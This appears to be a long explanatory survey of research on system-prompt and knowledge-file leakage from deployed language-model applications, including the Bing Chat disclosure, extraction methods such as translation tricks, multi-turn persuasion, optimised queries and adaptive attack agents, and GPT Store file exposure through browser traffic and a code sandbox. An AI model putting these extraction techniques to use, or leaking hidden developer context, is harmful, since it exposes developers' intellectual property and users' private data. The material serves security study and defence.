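# Measuring disclosure of system prompts and knowledge documents in deployed language-model applications

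## What a deployed application hides and who can reach it

A large language model takes a sequence of words and produces a likely continuation. Companies build applications such as customer-service assistants, tutors and coding tools on these models, and the applications nearly always send the model more text than the user typed. The developer writes standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which the application places before the conversation. The developer may also supply *knowledge documents*, reference text that the model needs to answer. Users do not see either on their screens, but they can often get an application to repeat both. Security researchers call this leakage or disclosure, and since about 2022 they have been trying to measure how common it is and how much of the hidden text comes out.

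### What the model receives for one question

A customer of an imaginary bicycle shop asks the assistant on its website whether she can return a helmet she has worn once. Before the question reaches the model, the shop's software assembles a request with several parts.

| Part of the input | Where it comes from | What it might contain | Visible to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developer | Discuss only the shop's business; offer an unhappy customer a voucher of up to £15; keep these instructions private | No |
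| Tool descriptions | The shop's developer | An order-lookup function that needs an order number; a voucher function that needs an amount | No |
| Retrieved passages | The shop's document store | A paragraph of the returns policy; a staff note on spotting crash damage | No |
| User message | The customer | The question about the helmet | Yes |

The passages in the third row arrive through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document store for each question and adds them to the model's input. Suppose the shop built its assistant on a commercial platform and uploaded its staff handbook there. The handbook is a *knowledge file*, a file from which the platform draws knowledge documents. The platform cuts the file into passages, or *chunks*, compares them with the customer's question, usually by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and adds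 the best matches to the request. If the handbook has 300 chunks and the software fetches two, the other 298 don't reach the model for that question, so no reply to it can quote them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the application places the system prompt before every query. The paper compares the prompt to the core logic of an ordinary program and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. When a customer asks about helmets on Monday and pedals on Tuesday, the model receives the same system prompt both times but different chunks of the knowledge documents. Researchers therefore have to treat the system prompt and the knowledge documents as separate *components* of the hidden input, each with its own leakage.

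### Why text hidden from the screen can still come out

The software joins all these parts into one sequence and splits it into tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers. The model computes each token of its reply from the tokens before it. It can apply the £15 limit only if the limit is in that sequence, and it can then also repeat the limit. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's account, compares this with a database, where an access rule can block a reader from a record altogether. A language model has no setting that lets it use a passage but prevents it from reproducing that passage.

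Many models receive markers that separate the developer's text from the user's, and developers train models to give the former more weight, but a model can still reveal the developer's text. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested models with such a separation and still recovered 86% of their test prompts, nearly whole, from GPT-4. Eric's small experiment from August 2026 suggests the same is true of a newer open-weight model, Gemma 4. He invented a confidential policy containing three facts and placed it in turn in the system prompt, a labelled block of developer instructions, a retrieved passage and a tool description. He sent each version to the model five times with a plain request for the policy, and in 19 of the 20 replies the model revealed at least two of the three facts. In another 20 runs, where he asked only for a summary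 of some public text, it revealed none.

Twenty requests to one model are too few to rank the four positions, and Eric declines to do so. His result also depends on how disclosures are counted. An exact search for a secret code word from the policy found it in only ten of the replies. In nine others, the model disclosed the policy but inserted stray formatting characters into the code word, so the search missed it.

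### The ordinary user as attacker

Studies of leakage usually assume an attacker with *black-box access*, who can send messages and read replies like any other user but cannot inspect the model or its full input. An *extraction attack* is one or more messages meant to make the application reveal hidden text. These messages range from direct requests to disguised ones.

Zhang and colleagues wrote this threat model down formally. Let $p$ be the system prompt and $q$ a user's query. The service returns

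$$f_p(q) = \mathrm{LM}(p, q),$$

the language model's output on the two together. The attacker sends queries $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, collects the replies, and combines them by any procedure she likes into a guess $g$ at the prompt. The authors set $k$ at about 100, because commercial services limit how fast and how cheaply a user can send messages, and they reset the service between queries so that no attempt builds on an earlier one. The attacker cannot see the model's weights, its architecture or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The whole procedure cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4 in 2023, so the budget is one that almost anybody could meet.

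With retrieval, the reply becomes $\mathrm{LM}(p, R(q), q)$, where $R(q)$ denotes the chunks that the software fetches for query $q$. The attacker uses the same message to select which documents enter the input and to try to extract them. A hundred queries can all target the same fixed system prompt, but they may retrieve only a small part of a large document store.

Yang and colleagues set looser limits on the attacker, allowing unrestricted queries and repeated interactions, which suits a public chatbot that anyone can revisit. Results under the two sets of limits are not directly comparable, because an application that withstands one attempt may fail on the fiftieth. Both sets exclude an employee who can read the server's files, an intruder who breaks into the document store, and an outsider who plants instructions in a web page that the model reads. Those dangers are real, but they require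 other measurements.

An attacker with black-box access also normally has no *ground truth*, the actual hidden text against which to check a suspected leak. When asked for a system prompt, a model can produce a convincing one that no developer wrote. The attacker does not initially know which model the application uses either, but may be able to identify it after recovering the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave their recovered prompts to six candidate models and chose the one whose output most resembled the service's. They identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services.

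### From a named attack to Bing Chat

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that users could make GPT-3 abandon its instructions by telling it to ignore them. The programmer Simon Willison named the weakness *prompt injection*, and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of the writing assistant Notion AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro (2022) divided such attacks by aim into *goal hijacking* and *prompt leaking*. Goal hijacking aims to redirect the model to a task the attacker chooses, while prompt leaking aims to make it print some or all of its initial instructions.

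Prompt leaking became widely known a few months later through the case of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the assistant to write out its instructions, as reported in Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the assistant's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Another line, which Willison (2023) reproduced, required the assistant to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The developers had therefore anticipated such requests, but the instruction to refuse them did not prevent the leak.

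The model might have invented Liu's text, but that Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer. By Friday Liu's original message had stopped working, but he soon found another that worked. On 14 February a Microsoft spokeswoman confirmed that the instructions were genuine and described them as part of an "evolving list of controls". Companies have confirmed few of the later cases in this way.

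### Whether a prompt is a secret

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their prompts secret. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2023 that many products ran on a model anyone could rent, so the prompt was the most significant part the seller had made. Someone who obtained it could more or less replicate the product. People also sold prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase. Yang and colleagues likewise call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property. Their survey of commercial platforms shows that many developers agree, since about 52% of the applications that leaked had prompts containing an instruction not to disclose them.

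By contrast, OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. This advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the seventh entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OWASP also advises developers to keep passwords and other credentials out of the prompt, and to enforce permissions in ordinary software that checks every request. Even without the exact wording, it adds, a persistent user can work out most of an application's restrictions by watching what it refuses.

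The bicycle shop's voucher limit is an example of this. If the voucher function accepts any amount and relies on the model to stay under £15, a customer who persuades the model to issue £500 has found a serious flaw, whether or not she has read the prompt. If the function itself rejects anything above £15, she gains little by learning the limit. In OWASP's example, a bank's chatbot discloses a daily transaction limit of $5,000, which supposedly lets attackers bypass the limit. That would follow only if the bank relied on the chatbot to enforce the limit, the design error OWASP warns against elsewhere in the same entry.

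This argument addresses security but not the commercial worry. A rival can benefit from copying the shop's carefully tuned instructions even if they contain no password. How much he gains depends on the application. If a simple assistant consists of a prompt and a rented model, the prompt may be nearly the whole product. An application that also relies on private documents and connections to company systems is harder to copy from its prompt alone. This difference may also explain why a laboratory can safely publish its prompt when a small developer cannot. Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted a version of the Claude 3 system prompt publicly in March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used it to check their own extraction. Reading the prompt did not give Anthropic's rivals the model, whereas a rival of the bicycle shop can rent the same model the shop uses.

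Platform operators have not settled how to treat these leaks. Yang and colleagues, in work published in June 2026, reported leaks to six operators. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability and acknowledged it under their bounty programmes. The other four assigned no formal severity. OpenAI says in its public policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because a developer cannot fix them one at a time like ordinary bugs.

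Disclosed prompts have also helped attackers do something worse. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where knowing the prompt's logic helped attackers misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. They cite another in an email assistant, where an attacker could expose the system prompt and bypass controls on what the assistant did. The lasting fix in both cases is to repair the tool or the control, but the leak made the weakness easier to find. Some leaked prompts also contain credentials or private documents, so disclosing them is harmful in itself.

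### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

In August 2026, a new edition of OWASP's list replaced the entry on system prompts with a broader one, *Hidden Context Exposure*, which now ranks eighth (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry covers developer instructions, retrieved policy text, tool descriptions and any other material that the application assembles for the model without showing it to the user. For the bicycle shop, this includes the first three rows of the table, whereas the 2025 entry covered only the first.

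OWASP also widened its definition of exposure. According to Eric, the 2026 definition covers unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction of the hidden material. An attacker who learns only a paraphrase of the voucher rule has therefore exposed it, but a test that searches replies for exact copies would miss this.

The advice to developers has barely changed. They should assume "that hidden context is discoverable", in the words that Invicti quotes, and keep secrets out of it. OWASP now explains more clearly how disclosure does damage. It treats exposure as an amplifier of other attacks and grades its severity by what the text contains and what the application relies on it to do. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's summary of the entry, puts a prompt with no secrets or security rules at the informational end of the scale, while embedded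 credentials can raise the leak to critical. A leak of only the names and parameters of an application's tools falls between the two and shows an attacker what to target next.

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports seeing this kind of reconnaissance in research on more than 170 deployed assistants, where an assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still describe its tools, its knowledge sources and the limits of what it would do. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a product to detect such probing and so has a commercial interest in emphasizing it. But the observation matters for counting leaks, because a tester who records only whether the application recited its system prompt would score that assistant as secure.

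## How a system prompt is drawn out in conversation

An attacker with black-box access controls only the messages she sends. The simplest extraction attack is to ask for the hidden text outright. She can also ask for it in a disguised form, work towards it over several messages, or have a computer search for wording that succeeds. Researchers first tested these attacks on short prompts and on models that companies have since replaced. More recent studies cover longer prompts and commercial coding tools.

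### Asking for earlier text

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so a request to repeat what came earlier can cover both. Zhang and colleagues wrote five such requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into another 100. For each hidden prompt, they sent all 105 requests to ten models. To save money, they sent GPT-4 only the 15 most effective requests. The hidden prompts were 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and 153 descriptions of a role for the model to play. A small model trained for the purpose then picked the reply most likely to match the hidden prompt.

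The researchers counted a prompt as approximately recovered if at least 90% of its tokens reappeared in the reply in the same order. On average across the three collections, they recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, and 95% from the largest version of Llama 2, the least resistant. When they required every sentence to match exactly, the averages ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%. More capable models tended to leak their prompts more often, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

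These results are out of date, since the 11 models are from 2023 or earlier and the prompts were short compared with those of many current products. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried direct requests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were about 100 tokens long and described only a persona. The most complex came from commercial services, ran to 4,000 tokens or more, and could include tool definitions, procedures and safety rules. The attack recovered less as complexity rose, and also when software showed the user only the model's final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls.

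Across all 150 prompts, the direct requests averaged 18% on Rouge-L, a measure of how much text reappears in the same order. The standard deviation was 29 points, which suggests that the requests recovered much of a few prompts and almost nothing of many others. Prompt length may not explain the difference, because the longer prompts also contained more kinds of instruction and some included defences. Li and colleagues also ended an attempt as soon as the service refused, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept sending messages.

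Plain requests still extract some long system prompts. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such request to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which was then running on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code disclosed its system prompt immediately. Its four sub-agents, which handle separate tasks under their own instructions, refused at first, but the main agent persuaded them to disclose theirs. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens. The researchers compared one sub-agent's disclosed prompt with text that others had recovered from the software package, and found that the wording differed but the content was nearly the same.

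### Changing the form of the answer

Some services run a filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. An attacker can avoid an exact match by asking for the prompt in another language, an encoding or an unusual layout. Zhang and colleagues used the translation method against Bard, Bing Chat, Claude and ChatGPT. They favoured languages such as Finnish and Japanese, which share little vocabulary with English, and translated the replies back. If the bicycle shop's assistant gives its voucher rule in Finnish, a filter that looks for the English text finds no match, but the customer still learns the £15 limit.

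A change of form can also get past the model's own refusals. Developers train models to refuse typical requests for hidden text, but this training may not generalise to unfamiliar formats. Zheng and colleagues call this *mismatched generalisation*, a term from earlier work on why safety training fails. The recovered text is usually less accurate, since back-translation changes words even when the model has translated its prompt faithfully.

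*Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts extraction attacks into 14 categories. Besides translation and encoding, these include splitting a request into pieces that the model must reassemble, inventing a special case in which disclosure is allowed, and making the model begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers wrote three attacks for each category and tested all 42 on seven models, using the prompts of 197 applications from OpenAI's platform. When the prompts had no added defence, the best single attack succeeded on 84% to 99% of them, depending on the model. The models also predate 2025, but later researchers have reused the attacks as a standard set of fixed templates.

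### Persuasion over several messages

An attacker can also split a request across messages that each look harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about an assistant's guidelines and later asks for more precise wording. Either message could come from an ordinary customer, and only the sequence shows that the user wants the text of the system prompt.

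Many of these attacks use techniques from the psychology of persuasion. Attackers may begin with a small request and enlarge it, or begin with an excessive one so that the next seems modest. They may claim authority, as Marvin von Hagen did with Bing Chat, or offer something in return. Each reply also becomes part of the model's input for the next message, so attackers can quote an earlier disclosure and ask the model to complete it.

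A tester who resets the conversation after every message can't observe attacks that unfold over several messages. Zhang and colleagues reset it this way, so their results cover only attacks that succeed in a single message. Nayan and colleagues caution against assuming that a serious attack must take several turns, since direct requests may succeed at once.

### Queries optimised on a substitute model

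Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, replaced handwritten wording with a mathematical search. The attacker cannot see the probabilities that the target model assigns to tokens, but she can see those of an open model on her own computer. She gives this substitute a set of stand-in system prompts and searches for one query that makes it repeat them all. For a stand-in prompt $e$ with tokens $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, and a query $q$, the probability that the model recites the whole prompt is

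$$\Pr(e \mid e, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(e_i \mid e, q, e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1}).$$

The search changes tokens of $q$ to maximize this probability across the stand-in prompts. It targets only the opening tokens of each prompt at first, then progressively longer stretches, because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. The finished query need not resemble human writing. The attacker then sends several such queries to the real application and keeps the longest text common to two replies.

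Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 applications on the platform Poe whose developers had made their prompts public, so the researchers could check the results. Four queries optimised on Llama 2 recovered the exact prompt of 68% of the applications, compared with 20% for handwritten queries from earlier work and 18% for search methods adapted from jailbreaking, which aims to elicit forbidden content. However, the prompts averaged only 97 tokens, and the method works only to the extent that the target model responds like Llama 2. A company may therefore weaken the attack unintentionally by replacing its model.

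### Agents that choose the next message

A person whose first attempt fails usually tries something else. Zheng and colleagues automated this with JustAsk, an agent built on a language model that chooses among 28 tactics. Half of the tactics use a single message and half use a sequence. The researchers wrote all 28 in advance, and the agent learns only which to use against a given target. It ranks each tactic $s$ by

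$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar r_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}},$$

where $\bar r_s$ is the tactic's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ is $\sqrt 2$. The second term is a bonus for tactics that the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that after ten attempts one tactic has succeeded in 60% of five tries, while another has failed in its only try. The first scores about 1.56 and the second about 2.15, so the agent gives the second another chance. As the agent has no ground truth during an attack, it treats agreement between replies as a sign of success.

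In January 2026 Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them, where success meant getting consistent replies rather than full disclosure. A single request to describe their own instructions was enough for 33 models, and the other eight required a longer conversation. Only one model gave actual prompt text. For 68% of the models, JustAsk obtained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

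Li and colleagues' own attack also adapts to replies. It fills in a template of the sections that a system prompt usually has, and uses the gaps to decide what to ask next. On GPT-4o, it scored 75% for similarity of meaning, against 63% for the best earlier method. On Rouge-L, which measures overlap in wording, it scored 17%, against 20% for the best earlier method.

### Three tries against one known prompt

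Zheng and colleagues also compared JustAsk with earlier attacks, using a 1,168-token system prompt they had supplied themselves. Each method had three tries against each of four models. They kept each method's best reply and scored its similarity in meaning to the true prompt, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Fall from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o |
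|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 41% |
| Raccoon's fixed templates | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 | 26% |
| Inversion model | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 | 22% |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 | 3% |

The inversion model, developed by a different group than Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, infers a prompt from an application's ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues treat DeepSeek V3 as the easiest target and GPT-4o as the hardest. They conclude that fixed attacks largely fail against resistant models, while JustAsk still works.

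The table only partly supports this. Raccoon's templates scored far higher than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash, tied with it on Claude Sonnet 4, and scored 0.026 lower on GPT-4o. They averaged 0.837 over the four models, against 0.762 for JustAsk. JustAsk's fall looks small partly because it started low. Measured from Gemini Flash, its easiest target, it fell by about 10%. These scores come from a single prompt, so a difference of 0.026 could easily be chance.

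JustAsk also can't have learned much in three tries, which are too few to test even an eighth of its tactics. In a separate experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no tactics scored 0.801 after three tries and JustAsk scored 0.756. JustAsk rose to 0.867 with five tries and 0.889 with ten, while the plain request stayed at about 0.80. Learning from replies seems to help, but only when the attacker gets more than three tries.

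The researchers could again check the results against the true prompts for two deployed coding tools, whose source code is public. With up to 15 tries, JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI, compared with 0.919 and 0.589 for Raccoon's templates. When Zheng and colleagues added Raccoon's templates to JustAsk's tactics, the combination matched the higher of the two scores on each tool.

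### Why "do not reveal this" often fails

A developer's obvious response is to add an instruction to keep the prompt private. Yang and colleagues found that many applications with such an instruction still leak. Their survey cannot show how much the instruction helps, because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak. In a more informative, controlled test, Zheng and colleagues added a simple instruction to known prompts on four models from late 2025. The average similarity of the extracted text to the original fell only from 0.719 to 0.676, and on Claude Opus 4.5 it rose slightly.

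The instruction sometimes works, but how well depends heavily on the model and on what the instruction says. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best single attack on a November 2023 GPT-4 model succeeded on 99% of undefended prompts, but on an average of 3% after the researchers added a defensive text. On Llama 2, the same change reduced success only from 95% to 90%.

An instruction to keep text private is only more text in the model's input, so it works only if the model follows it. A software filter, by contrast, can withhold a reply whatever the model has generated. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful prompt injection to models imperfectly following the order of priority developers intend, in which the system's instructions outrank the user's. Developers also train models to be helpful, which a persuasive user can exploit to get around the instruction.

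### The attention-drift account

Yang and colleagues looked inside models for a more specific explanation. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, which determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. The weights add up to one, so tokens compete for them. The researchers compared the attention going to two parts of the input, the defensive instruction and the attacker's query. They defined the *defence attention ratio* as

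$$\mathrm{DAR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{def}}}{A_{\mathrm{def}} + A_{\mathrm{adv}}},$$

where $A_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the average attention that the generated tokens pay to a token of the defensive instruction and $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the average they pay to a token of the query. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. If defensive tokens receive an average of 0.002 and query tokens 0.006, the ratio is 0.25.

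Yang and colleagues combined ten system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attacks into 200,000 tests for each of three small open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones. They call this *attention drift*, meaning that attention shifts from the defensive instruction to the query as the model generates its reply. But the difference was already present at the first generated token, so much of it arises before the reply begins.

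They then traced the difference through four stages of the attention calculation. The model first represents each input token as a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which hardly differed between the two groups of tokens. It then turns each hidden state into a *key*, and a small gap appeared in favour of the query. Next, it scores each key by comparing it with a vector for the token it is about to generate. Query tokens scored higher, which the authors attribute to their closer match to what the model is about to write. Finally, a function called *softmax* raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values add up to one. This step made the gap much larger.

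Most scores were negative and contributed little after softmax. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the outcome from the scores at or above zero. Write $n$ for the number of tokens in a group, $r$ for the fraction of them with such scores and $m$ for the mean of those scores, with the subscript $q$ for the query and $d$ for the defensive instruction. The query's total attention, as a multiple of the defensive instruction's, is then roughly

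$$\frac{n_q}{n_d} \cdot \frac{r_q}{r_d} \cdot e^{m_q - m_d}.$$

The table gives their measurements from successful attacks. Its last column applies the formula to a query and a defensive instruction of equal length.

| Model | Share of scores at or above zero (query / defence) | Mean of those scores (query / defence) | Implied attention to query relative to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.54% / 1.39% | 0.335 / 0.242 | 1.2 times |
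| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.58% / 3.31% | 0.727 / 0.631 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral-7B | 8.71% / 5.84% | 0.616 / 0.523 | 1.6 times |

Softmax can widen a small gap, but an advantage of 1.2 times seems too small to explain the example of a successful attack on Llama 2, in which the defensive instruction received almost no attention. A few very high scores could produce a larger gap than these averages imply, because softmax magnifies high scores most. The measurements also leave out failed attacks, so they do not show whether the query's advantage was smaller when the model refused.

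### What would show that attention causes the leak

Yang and colleagues sometimes call attention drift a root cause of leakage, but they observed only an association, in three small models from 2023 and 2024. Attention and disclosure might both depend on something else, such as how closely a query resembles the requests that a model learned to refuse. The refusal might also cause the difference in attention, since a model that is about to refuse may draw on the defensive instruction for its wording, which would raise the ratio.

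A causal test would keep the prompt, the defensive instruction and the query the same and change only the attention. Researchers could raise the attention scores of the defensive tokens in attacks that had succeeded and see whether the model now refused, then lower them in attacks that had failed and see whether it now leaked the prompt. They would also need to raise the scores of some unrelated tokens by the same amount, in case any disturbance stops the model from reciting its prompt. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a similar intervention on a different problem, the fading influence of a prompt over a long continuation. Raising the scores of the prompt's tokens to offset their shrinking share of attention removed much of the fading. In some tests, though, the correction overshot, and the paper takes this as a sign that the attention a text receives is not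 the same as the information carried from it.

Yang and colleagues' defence comes closer to such a test. They added a short set of trained vectors after the defensive instruction, partly to draw attention back to it, and leakage fell. When they removed the attention goal from the training, the defence weakened. But they had also trained the vectors to make the model refuse, and even vectors trained for a single purpose can affect more than attention. The result is therefore consistent with attention playing a causal role, but does not establish it.

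Even a clear causal result would not cover every leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that had been instructed to protect a secret number. The attackers sent harmless prompts on unrelated subjects and tried to infer the number from the replies. A version of the method extracted full Social Security numbers from an agent built to resemble a commercial product. No message asked for the secret, so the model had no request to refuse.

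## How attached knowledge files leak from an application platform

An application can disclose a hidden document even when the model's reply contains none of it. After a developer uploads a file, the platform's software stores, lists and searches it, and may pass it to other tools. At each step, the software can send data to the user's browser. Researchers have studied this most closely on OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs.

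### From upload to reply

Suppose the bicycle shop had built its assistant as a GPT. The developer would write a system prompt, attach up to 20 knowledge files and choose which built-in tools to switch on. OpenAI's servers would then store the files and prepare their text for searching.

A customer first sees an introduction page with the GPT's name and description. When she sends a message, her browser and the server exchange structured messages, which Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) call *flows* in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. Some flows set up the conversation, others contain search results, and the last ones contain the reply. The browser displays only part of this, but the customer can inspect the rest with ordinary tools because it has already reached her computer. She has no special access to the server, but she can see some of what the software gave the model. Studies of prompt extraction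 usually define black-box access in a way that rules this out.

Shen and colleagues started from descriptive records (metadata) for 651,022 GPTs, which a crawler had collected on 17 July 2024 by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words. OpenAI allowed each account 40 messages every three hours, and the researchers estimated that testing the whole store at that rate would take four to six years. They selected the 1,000 most-used GPTs and another 500 at random, and were able to open conversations with 1,466 of them. They recorded 11,820 flows and one reply from each GPT. About two-thirds of the sample therefore consists of the most popular GPTs, which may not resemble the typical one.

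The researchers graded disclosure by seven kinds of information about the files: their IDs, types, number, sizes, titles, text content, and the original files. They consider the last three the most sensitive, but note that even an ID may matter if a GPT holds medical records. Text content is the text the platform has extracted from a file, while the original file also includes layout and pictures. They found five routes by which this information leaked from the platform.

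| Route | ID | Type | Number | Size | Title | Content | Original file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Initialisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieval | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Code sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | No |

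The last row covers ordinary extraction attacks. Its entries are unreliable because some replies left out files and others named files that did not exist. The other four routes involve the software around the model.

### What the browser receives before any answer

When a browser loaded a GPT's introduction page, the store's server sent it a record that included the ID and type of every attached file, though the page used neither. Security engineers call this *excessive data exposure*, meaning that the server sends more data than the page needs and relies on the browser to hide the rest. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already listed attached files among the fields in these records and noted that users could request data that the page did not show.

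Shen and colleagues used the same records to count knowledge files. They found that 154,870 GPTs, or 23.79% of the total, had at least one file, and that these GPTs had an average of four each. Developers had uploaded 175 types of file, but well over half of the files were PDFs (406,411).

The *initialisation* route opened when a user began a conversation. The first flow, which configured the GPT, listed each knowledge file's ID, title, type and size. In the example that Shen and colleagues print, a setting marks the flow as hidden from the conversation, but the browser still received it. If the bicycle shop had attached a file called "Spring price rises by supplier", a rival would learn something from the title without reading the file.

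### The text that retrieval sends

After initialisation, many GPTs called a built-in search tool several times. Each call returned one knowledge file, and the resulting flow contained the file's ID, title and full text, whereas the usual RAG design would have needed only a few chunks. Shen and colleagues found that this exposed the text of 55.3% of the knowledge files in the tested GPTs.

The share varied by file type. The flows contained the text of 320 of 360 .docx Word documents (89%) and 1,752 of 3,404 PDFs (51%), but only 22 of 255 files (9%) in Markdown, a plain-text format. The flows never contained images, videos or compressed archives.

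Whether a file was exposed seems to depend largely on its size. Within each GPT, the exposed files were always the smallest. The software appeared to add files from smallest to largest until their combined length reached about 100,000 tokens. If the bicycle shop had a returns policy of 3,000 tokens, a handbook of 60,000 and a parts catalogue of 90,000, the customer's browser would receive the first two but not the catalogue. OpenAI has not documented the rule, so this is an inference from which files were exposed.

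If the inference is right, the exposed files probably held much less than 55.3% of the text, because they were the smallest ones. The files in the tested GPTs averaged 117,686 tokens. A GPT with four files of that size would hold about 470,000 tokens, and the cutoff would expose roughly a fifth of those at most. Anyone comparing this result with a study that counts leaked chunks would need to convert between files and chunks.

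Shen and colleagues also compared a user message that asked about the files with one that contained no request, and saw no difference in the initialisation and retrieval flows. These flows therefore leaked data without an attack prompt that the model could have refused.

Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), a separate group, report much the same leak in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*. They tested 8,000 popular GPTs, of which 1,331 had knowledge files. Reading the network traffic gave them 3,645 complete files from 618 GPTs, including a bank's internal audit records of transactions. Asking in the chat gave them file names or a general account of the contents from 885 GPTs. A test confined to the chat would have counted more GPTs as leaking but missed the most serious disclosures, so neither count can replace the other.

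### The code sandbox

Original files leaked through Code Interpreter, a built-in tool that lets the model write and run programs. The programs run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to protect the rest of the system from faulty or malicious code. When a developer enabled the tool, the platform placed all of the GPT's knowledge files in the sandbox.

OpenAI let developers download their own files but returned an error when other users tried. The restriction did not cover everything that code in the sandbox could do with the files, however, and Shen and colleagues found that a user without download rights could still get the originals through the tool that ran this code. They classify the flaw as *broken access control*, meaning that software fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. OWASP ranked this first in its 2021 list of web application risks. The model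 wrote the code that leaked the files, but the same code would have released nothing if the platform had applied its download rule consistently.

To see how common the flaw was, the researchers took a random sample of 450 GPTs with knowledge files.

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that released original files | Files held | Files released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,266 | 1,177 (92.97%) |
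| Off | 154 | 0 | 587 | 0 |

Developers chose whether to turn the tool on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those differences hardly affect the comparison, because with the tool off there was no sandbox from which the files could leak.

Twelve GPTs with the tool on did not release their files. In six of them, the tool was misconfigured and could not produce a download link for any file, including users' own uploads. The other six refused, and their system prompts contained instructions against disclosing the files. Shen and colleagues could still read file contents from these GPTs in the retrieval flows, so a tester who looked only at the conversation would have wrongly recorded six successful defences.

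To estimate leakage across the store, the researchers applied the sample's 95.95% release rate to the 83,208 GPTs in their metadata that had both knowledge files and Code Interpreter. This gives about 79,838 GPTs, or roughly one in eight of all those they catalogued. The sampling error on the percentage is about two points either way. However, 54% of GPTs with files in the metadata had Code Interpreter on, compared with 66% of the sample, a gap too large to be due to chance. The sample may therefore represent the store less well than its size suggests, although the release rate was so high that a more representative sample would probably not change the estimate much.

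Two of the researchers then reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained. They labelled 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright, 365 as legitimate or potentially so, and 38 as unknown. They judged the files separately and agreed in 94.7% of cases. The infringing group included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal reports from a listed company worth about $400 million, and training materials for certification exams priced at over $2,000.

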